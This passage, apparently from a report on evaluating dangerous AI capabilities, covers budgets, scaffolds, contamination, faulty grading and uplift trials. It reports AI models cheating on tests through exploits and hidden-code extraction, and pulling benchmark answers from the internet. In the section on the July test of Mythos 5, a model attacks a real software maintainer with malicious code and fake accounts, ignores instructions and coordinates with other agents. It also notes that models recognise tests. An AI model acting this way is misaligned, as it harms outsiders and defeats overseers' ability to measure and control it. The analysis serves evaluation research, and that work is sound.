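Suppose a model solves 41% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 44% within 50 million. Its score rises by $3/0.301 \approx 10$ points per tenfold increase in budget. If the cut-off is 50%, the model is six points short, and at this rate it would need $10^{6/10} \approx 4$ times the budget, or 200 million tokens, to reach it. AISI reported an average cost of about \$10 per run with its cap of 50 million, so a 200-million-token run might cost around \$40. A criminal group could easily afford the difference, but a developer that looked only at the 44% score would leave the model out of the tier.

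However, the slope depends on few results. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, a rise of three points comes from about 11 successes in 355 runs. Eleven successes are compatible with an expected number from about 5 to 20. The slope could therefore be between 5 and 18, and the budget needed to reach the cut-off could be from 2 to 15 times the one tested. Even these ranges are too narrow, because repeated runs on the same task aren't independent.

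The curve may also change shape beyond the cap. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's average progress levelled off before it reached all 32 steps. A curve can also start flat and rise later. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only complete takeovers would have seen none, and could have concluded that a larger budget would not help. AISI regards predicting high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open problem. If an attacker could afford the larger budget, the developer should pay for a test at that budget.

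### When the test helps more than the world would

Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it is by giving it help that an attacker wouldn't have. McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks in two versions. In one, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

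Allowing resubmission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback did not significantly change the eventual success rate on the other three benchmarks.

Even the results without feedback overstate the models' performance, because the at-least-once rule was also applied within each run, so a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A real user wouldn't know which answer to keep, although in a small pilot another language model could often pick out the good one.

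The same issue arises when an evaluator splits one budget between several runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs solved 61% of the questions at least once, compared with 42% for one long run with the same total budget. Someone who can't recognise a correct answer wouldn't benefit from those extra 19 points. Splitting the budget can also hide an ability if each run becomes too short. On FrontierMath, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget exceeded roughly 9 million tokens.

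Whether feedback is realistic depends on the attack. An exploit developer with a copy of the target program gets feedback anyway, so AISI's decision to give it in its cyber tests seems fair. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may never learn which step went wrong. A biology test that marks each answer right or wrong and lets the model try again would therefore overstate the help that person gets.

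Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those problems. Attackers can't look up an exploit for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, even with internet access.

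### How much the scaffold matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model gets very different scores with different scaffolds. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The model would have exceeded a 50% cut-off only with Claude Code. But published scores may come from runs that also differ in other ways, such as the budget, so controlled studies are more informative.

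Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the same model fills all three roles.

On the harder of two sets of tasks, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points if runs affected by a software defect are excluded, and by 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the scaffold. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which few attackers would do. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.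 On the same tasks, the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both leading models, were 6 and 17 points.

Dan and colleagues found smaller effects. They ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with three scaffolds on 642 software problems. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved more than 95% of the problems with every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved problem with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. On harder tasks with a tight token limit, a difference like that could easily affect scores.

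A scaffold's small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions on different models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared scaffolds on tests of bias, truthfulness and similar traits. These tests measure how models behave rather than what they can do, so the results are only indirect evidence about ability. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation across about 60,000 results. Yet on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and correct another model's score by the same amount.

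Small tests make it hard to distinguish a scaffold's effect from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by four tasks out of 15, but rerunning another model-scaffold pair unchanged moved its score by two tasks.

An evaluator who tries several scaffolds and reports the best result will tend to overstate the model's ability. With 20 tasks and the 7.5-point standard deviation between runs calculated earlier, the best of three equally good scaffolds would score about 6 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

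### Matching the effort to the attacker

There is no natural end to elicitation, since an evaluator could always try a better scaffold or a larger budget. The threat scenario provides a stopping point. The evaluator should give the model about what the attacker in that scenario could give it. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators justify the budget, the number of submissions and the feedback by the kind of actor they have in mind. Here is how this might look for three attackers, with invented budgets:

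| Attacker | Computing budget | Scaffold and tools | Fine-tuning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a chatbot subscription | What the subscription allows | The product as released | None | What they can see for themselves |
| A criminal group attacking hospitals | Hundreds of dollars per target | Public scaffolds and hacking software | Only what the developer offers to customers | Whether each step gets them further into the network |
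| A state that has stolen the model's weights | Millions of dollars | Built for the purpose | Unlimited, including removal of refusals | Trials on its own copy of the target |

A test can be informative even if the model gets more or less help than an attacker could give it. Failure with more help is stronger evidence of safety than failure with the same help, and success with less help is stronger evidence of danger. Failure with less help and success with more help are weak evidence. A developer that wants to clear a model should therefore err towards more elicitation.

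The attacker's resources also grow after the test. Tokens get cheaper and people publish better scaffolds, while the model may stay available for years. The evaluator should allow for the resources an attacker could have by the next assessment. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them later, so the evaluator has to allow for much more.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget within the attacker's means by calculating the cost per success at several levels. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. A cost-conscious criminal would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is less suitable for representing a state that wants to get into one particular network and can afford many expensive failures.

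Published frameworks differ widely in how well they specify elicitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match that of realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. The companies did worse on explaining how they account for later gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar improvements. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. In its framework, Microsoft commits to retesting models at least every six months to account for such gains.

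These scores measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more or less in practice. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic now uses version 3.4 of its policy, so its scores may be out of date.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework's position that any one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. This principle is right, but it doesn't specify how many tokens an evaluator should allow or how far the model's real ability might exceed that bound.

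Evaluators often don't publish the limits they set, so outsiders can't check whether the elicitation matched the threat. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for the benchmarks in their study, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit. Academic papers omit even more basic details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on.

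A developer that reports a score below the cut-off should also report at least the budget, the scaffold, the feedback, and how fast the score was rising at the budget cap. Readers could then estimate whether an attacker with a few times the budget would exceed the cut-off.

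## Checking for unusual test conditions

An evaluator can choose good tasks, give the model all the help it needs and still get a misleading score because something about the test was odd. In the invented hospital example, somebody might have published a walkthrough of three of the mock networks before the developer trained the model. The grader might accept a fake login page as proof of a break-in, or a server might crash halfway through a run. Some of these conditions create an exceedance and others hide one:

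| Condition | Effect on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or solutions in the training data | Raises the score | Test on newly written tasks |
| Cheating | Raises the score if it counts as success, and may lower it if it counts as failure | Read the runs, score them under each rule, close the loophole and rerun |
| Faulty grader | Either | Grade a sample of successes and failures by hand |
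| Faulty infrastructure | Usually lowers the score | Run a known solution first, and search the logs for crashes |
| Target's defences switched off | Raises the score | Repeat with the defences on |
| Model's safeguards switched off | Makes the released product look more dangerous | Test with and without them |
| Open internet access | Raises the score if the model can find answers | Record the traffic, and block sites that hold solutions |
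| Model recognises the test | Either | Read its reasoning, and ask it afterwards what the test was for |

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which would hide an exceedance.

### Tasks the model has seen before

Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. A few leaked tasks can decide a designation. The binomial rule designates any model that solves five or more of 20 tasks, so a model that solves 10% of unfamiliar tasks has a 4% chance of a false designation. If it has memorised the solutions to four of the tasks, it needs to solve only one of the other 16, and the chance rises to $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$.

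The evaluator can write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores, but this check is crude when the sets are small. If a model solves ten of 20 old tasks and four of 20 new ones, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in 20. The drop could also mean that the new tasks are harder. It seems better to base the designation on the new tasks alone and treat the gap as a warning about older scores.

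Memorised material can still be dangerous. For example, a model could use a memorised exploit to attack a flaw that many hospitals haven't patched. That ability counts towards a capability threshold for breaking into such hospitals, but not towards one for discovering new flaws.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result by more than any of the statistical corrections so far. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

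METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

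| Cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows where the range comes from. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person about 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. Leaving them out gives a rate of three out of six, or 50%, and a horizon of about 16 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 70% and a horizon above 16 hours. If the suite has no tasks longer than these, the evaluator has to extend the curve past the data to find where it falls to 50%, and a slightly flatter curve can add hundreds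 of hours. METR says the 270-hour figure is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Each rule makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Let $s$ be the share of runs with an honest success and $c$ the share with cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of $s$, which assumes that the model would have failed every one of those runs. Counting it as success gives $s + c$, which assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving the runs out gives

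$$\frac{s}{1-c},$$

which assumes that they would have gone like the others. That is doubtful, because a model probably has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard. Leaving them out also removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide. Even the 11.3 hours could be too high, since METR can only mark cheating as failure when it detects it.

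Suppose a developer had set a cut-off for automated AI research at 40 hours, a working week. Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours is well below this, although the interval just reaches the cut-off. The estimate of 71 hours is above it, but the interval includes 13 hours. The estimate of 270 hours is far above it. So the same runs would support leaving the model out of the tier or putting it in, depending on a scoring rule that has nothing to do with AI research.

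METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgment is reasonable and consistent with the 11.3-hour figure, which Transformer puts roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it, and developers most need to catch such models. The other benchmarks may also have loopholes. A rerun with the known loopholes closed would be more informative. Ideally, it would also use clearer instructions, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

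Cheating can also be evidence of a different dangerous ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental agents had exploited flaws in their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Indian Express, they retrieved the benchmark's answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. A benchmark score from those runs would be invalid, but the agents had broken into a real company's systems, which is closer to what OpenAI's cyber tiers describe than most benchmark tasks. An evaluator should remove such a run from the score and assess the break-in separately.

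### Faults in grading and infrastructure

A model's answer can be graded wrongly even when the model makes an honest attempt. In the study of scaffolds and safety tests described earlier, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On most of the tests, measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two versions also used different graders, so the gap reflects the whole test procedure, not a change in the model. Gringras also rescored some answers by searching for keywords typical of refusals. Using this method instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four out of five exploratory findings.

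Evaluators tend to look for grading errors in surprising successes, which biases the count downward. Suppose a model solves five of 20 tasks, enough for a high-risk designation under the binomial rule. The grader wrongly fails one of the five and wrongly passes another task, so the recorded total is still five. An evaluator who checks only the successes will remove the false one and report four, and the model won't be designated. Checking the failures as well would recover the wrongly failed task and bring the total back to five.

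Infrastructure faults mostly cause failures. A crash can be related to the task, since a run that lasts ten hours has more time to crash than one that lasts ten minutes. Dropping every crashed run may therefore remove mostly long tasks, as dropping METR's cheating runs did. Rerunning the crashed runs is better, provided the evaluator reruns all of them and not only the ones that would help the preferred conclusion.

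A fault can also connect a model to something it shouldn't reach. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had initially reported only three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 runs, so even a large search can be incomplete. Testing the connection before the first run would have taken far less work than reviewing the runs afterward.

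Mistakes in the write-up matter too. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a grading change that the published scores did not yet reflect. The test was not one of the company's dangerous-capability tests, but the same mistake could happen in one of those. Storing the grader version with every score would make such a mistake easier to notice.

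### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's July cyber tests took place under several unusual conditions. AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, asking them to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* explains that it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

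Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because the agents had open internet access, one run could change the conditions of later runs, so the nine runs can't all count as separate observations.

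The test conditions probably also made the behaviour more common. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Nobody had told the models to stay off real systems either. But AISI found that the mistake did not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs a model misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

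AISI then replayed the worst run to find out how much the conditions mattered. In the original test, the scaffold had replaced earlier parts of long runs with summaries. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) edited the summary from just before the malicious submission to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

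They made up to 16 such edits. After about four, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples (Wilson interval 4% to 30%). The mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked despite saying, when asked, that it would harm real people.

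Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack therefore wasn't a freak result of random sampling once the run had reached that point. The replays don't measure how often runs get there, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general.

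### A model that recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges and ran eight models on them to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one scenario. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and recorded the most common explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
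|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Recognising the test can bias these rates in either direction. A model that concludes its targets are fake may attack when it would hold back in reality, which makes its rate too high. If it concludes that its behaviour is being tested, it may hold back more than usual, and the rate will be too low. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replays for the same reason. Mythos 5 suspected that the challenge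 was a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and the researchers can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

The two models therefore scored 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, but it might judge differently if it didn't suspect a test. Evaluators can check the first possibility fairly easily by reducing the obstacles. Checking the second requires a more realistic simulation, and evaluators will have to keep improving their simulations as models get better at noticing flaws.

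The simulation can also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to recognition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers an AISI test from September in which Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would probably have refused, so in that respect the test made an attack more likely. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, so unclear instructions weren't the only cause.

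### How Anthropic and AISI responded

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and interprets the increase as a response to uncertainty.

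Anthropic published its analysis of the AISI incident in October, more than two months after changing the rating. That order seems right, because a developer that doesn't yet know whether the test conditions explain a worrying result can count the result provisionally and revise the rating after investigating. But outsiders can't tell what finding would have returned the rating to "very low".

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Models tested since then may have less access than Mythos 5 had, so a lower score could be due to the new controls. Rerunning an older model under these controls would show how much they affect scores. Other evaluators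 still face the problem of agents acting on real systems during tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed a research group's real website and impersonated its staff.

### When to set a result aside

An evaluator has good reason to exclude a run if a fault stopped it from measuring what the test was for. But nearly every run has something odd about it, and people look harder for a fault when they dislike the result. Suppose five solved tasks out of 20 trigger a high-risk designation, and a developer who sees exactly five can always find a reason to discount one. The trigger is then effectively six. A model that solves 25% of such tasks would escape designation 62% of the time instead of 41%, and 79% of the time if the developer can discount two.

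Setting the exclusion rules before testing prevents this. The plan should list faults the evaluator can establish without looking at the score, such as a crash in the server log or a known solution that the grader rejects. It should also say whether the evaluator will drop or repeat the affected runs, and how cheating will count. Medical researchers often publish such plans in advance, a practice called pre-registration, but Gringras describes it as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

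Florida's rule for polluted water instead allowed for 10% of samples to be unreliable, so nobody had to decide which ones. That suits water samples, because a laboratory often can't tell afterwards that a bottle was contaminated. An AI evaluator has a full record of each run and can usually find out what happened, so excluding individual runs makes more sense, provided the rules for doing so are set in advance.

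No plan covers every fault. After registering the study, Gringras discovered that one set of questions, meant to measure sycophancy, didn't test a safety property at all. Gringras registered replacement questions in an addendum and kept the originals as a control, so readers could see what had changed and why. An evaluator who finds an unforeseen fault in a capability test can similarly report the score with and without the affected runs, as METR did for Sol. If both scores are on the same side of the cut-off, the fault doesn't affect the designation. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to repair the test and run it again.

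### When the rare condition is the danger

The objection to excluding results from unusual test conditions is that some of the worst harm happens under such conditions. An attacker can deliberately create a condition that arose in the test by accident, so its rarity in testing is little reassurance. For example, someone who steals a model's weights will have the model without its safeguards, even though most users never will.

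Heavy use also produces rare conditions without any attacker. Suppose a situation like the one in AISI's worst run came up once in a million agent runs, and users started ten million runs a day. The situation would come up about ten times a day, and a model that attacked in 83% of those cases would attack about eight times a day.

Before excluding a result, the evaluator should check whether the condition that produced it could occur outside the test. A model usually wouldn't find the answers left on its machine in real use, so the evaluator can exclude successes that depended on them. The faulty prompt in AISI's challenge could have a real equivalent, because ordinary users also set tasks that are impossible within the rules. A model that responds by attacking strangers is dangerous to those users and to others, so the evaluator should keep the result and state the condition beside it.

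The same applies when a model's reasoning states that its targets are simulated. The behaviour could also occur outside a test, since Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real person was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but such a file is just as likely when a human maintainer uses those tools. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that it is in a simulation.

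## Choosing what to compare the model with

A river can exceed a pollution limit for natural reasons. Arsenic seeps into some streams from volcanic rock, and slow, swampy water often holds little oxygen even when it is clean. Regulators can allow for this by setting a river's limit at its natural background level, which they estimate from reference sites on similar waters that people have barely disturbed. Suppose 8 of 20 samples from a swampy stream below a factory fall short of the oxygen limit. If 7 of 20 samples from undisturbed streams nearby do too, the regulator has little reason to blame the factory.

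An evaluator has to choose a baseline for an AI capability because there is no natural level to measure. The same test result can look alarming or harmless depending on this choice.

### One result against five baselines

Suppose people with no hacking experience use a new model to attack a mock hospital network, and 60% of them get in. This figure and the baselines below are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate | What the 60% seems to show |
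|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 30% | The model doubles a novice's chances |
| Professional security testers without AI | 90% | The model doesn't turn a novice into a professional |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 55% | Little has changed since the last release |
| Novices with the best open-weight model | 50% | The model adds little to what criminals can already download |
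| Novices with the tools of two years earlier | 15% | Novices have become four times as successful |

All five statements can be true at once, but they support different decisions. This also happens in real tests. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of 33 questions about biological weapons and compared its answers with those of experts with relevant doctorates. The model did better than the experts on 17 questions, just over half, so it would have exceeded a cut-off of "better than the experts on most questions". But it fell well short of the cut-off Anthropic had set, which was 27. Two earlier Claude models had each scored 18, so compared with them Opus 4 seemed to have made no progress.

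Some companies write a baseline into their capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles the thresholds that companies use for cyberattacks. Amazon's requires a material improvement "beyond other publicly available research or tools". One of Meta's describes an automated attack that costs significantly less than the same service on the black market. The AI developer Magic asks whether its model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, describes what the model can do without comparing it with anything.

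This kind of baseline can change even if nobody edits the threshold. Suppose finding a new flaw costs an expert \$100,000 without AI and \$10,000 with a new model. That tenfold reduction meets Magic's criterion. But if other companies' models have already brought the cost down to \$30,000, the same model reduces it only threefold.

Biology tests mostly compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies this by saying that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The choice made sense when few people used chatbots, but an attacker without any AI is increasingly unrealistic. Researchers who want a control group without AI have to block AI tools on its computers, and some participants may still use them. The comparison therefore measures what AI as a whole adds rather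 than what releasing one more model would add.

### Earlier models and gradual drift

A previous model is the easiest baseline to use, because the developer already has its scores. The comparison also makes sense, because if people have used the old model for months without serious harm and the new one is no more capable, the new one is probably safe too.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a large increase that happens in small steps. Suppose a developer clears each model because it scores only 15% higher than the one before. After five releases, the score has doubled ($1.15^5 \approx 2.0$), though no single comparison looked alarming. Small test sets make this worse because a 15% increase is often within the margin of error.

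Anthropic ran into this problem with a test of "creative biology", which asks how to engineer harmless organisms in unusual ways. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08, about the same as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.41 ± 0.10. No human baseline existed yet, but the test's makers expected experts to score only about 0.10, less than a quarter of Opus 4's score. Anthropic warned that comparisons with earlier models can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual change hides the crossing of an important threshold, and it treated the result as only weak evidence that the model was safe.

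The developer can avoid most of the drift by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and comparing every later model with it. It then sees the full doubling after five releases. But the old model needs the same scaffold and computing budget as the new one, or the comparison will also measure improvements in elicitation.

### The case for measuring marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. CSIS argues that tests of dangerous abilities should measure marginal risk, and that it depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory with trained staff and equipment may need help with one difficult step, whereas a novice needs help with nearly every step. CSIS notes that NIST's guidelines on misuse take a similar approach.

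There are good reasons to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and published information. If criminals can already download a model that does the same thing, blocking requests to the new model inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows the criminals down. Measuring marginal risk also keeps evaluators from treating an impressive answer as dangerous when the same answer is in a textbook.

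The main objection is that the same drift returns, now across the industry. Company A releases a model slightly more dangerous than any other available. Company B then compares its next model with A's and finds a small marginal risk, and A does the same in turn. Each company's finding may be correct, but together their releases raise the risk a great deal. Similar reasoning underlies Google's option to accept weaker security when other companies' comparable models are no better protected.

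Anthropic's figures show how much the baseline matters. In its trials of planning for biological weapons, Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 2.53 over the internet alone, and Sonnet 3.7 by a factor of 1.53. If attackers already had Sonnet 3.7, switching to Opus 4 would improve their scores by a factor of only about $2.53/1.53 \approx 1.65$, though this estimate is rough because the trials took place in different rounds of testing. Anthropic's lower cut-off was 2.8, which is close to 2.53 but far above 1.65.

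It seems best to base a designation on what the model enables people to do, measured against a fixed baseline, and then use marginal risk to help decide which safeguards are worth adding. A developer might reasonably decide that a filter would achieve little because an equally capable model is freely available, but its own model would still have the capability.

The comparison must also be with tools that attackers can get. An open-weight model stays available once people have copied it. A competitor's model behind filters and account checks is less useful to an attacker, and the competitor can withdraw it. A developer that counts that model's full capabilities as already available to attackers will underestimate the risk its own model adds.

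### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial directly measures a model's effect on people's performance. The evaluator recruits people who resemble the attacker in the threat scenario, such as science graduates without laboratory experience, and randomly assigns them to two groups. Both groups get the same task and amount of time, but only one gets the model, usually with its safeguards removed. Graders who don't know which participants had the model then score the results. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

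These trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed a human uplift trial for only one of the seven AI developers in its July 2025 index, Anthropic. The trials also tend to be small, which limits what they can show.

Suppose ten people attack the mock hospital network with the model and six succeed, while three of ten people succeed with only the internet. The ratio of the success rates is 2. With $a$ successes in one group, $b$ in the other and $n$ people in each, an approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

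$$\ln\frac{a}{b} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n}}.$$

For six against three, this is $0.69 \pm 1.07$, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7, which would mean the model made people less successful, to 5.9. Even if the model had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to it 18% of the time.

If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, the developer would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that the model helps at all. To rule out a dangerous level of help, the interval around a ratio of 2 would have to end below 2.8, which would take about 100 people per group.

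The Opus 4 trial had groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
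| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which contributed to its precautionary designation of the model.

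That caution was justified, because the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 is tiny for groups of this size. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants, which is the most favourable interpretation, a rough 95% interval for the ratio with nine people per group is 1.8 to 3.6. The ratio depends as much on the control group as on the model. It would have been exactly 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have taken only one of its nine participants scoring about 23 points lower.

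No model could have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score of 100% would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. A developer can prevent this by running the control group first, or by checking the cut-offs against a range of plausible control scores.

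### Ratios and differences

Ratios can also be a poor guide to harm. Suppose one model raises attackers' success rate from 1% to 5%, and another raises it from 40% to 80%. The ratios are 5 and 2, so a cut-off of either 2.8 or 5 would catch only the first model. But among 1,000 attackers, the first model adds 40 successful attacks and the second adds 400. The difference between the success rates is more relevant to a developer worried about the number of successful attacks.

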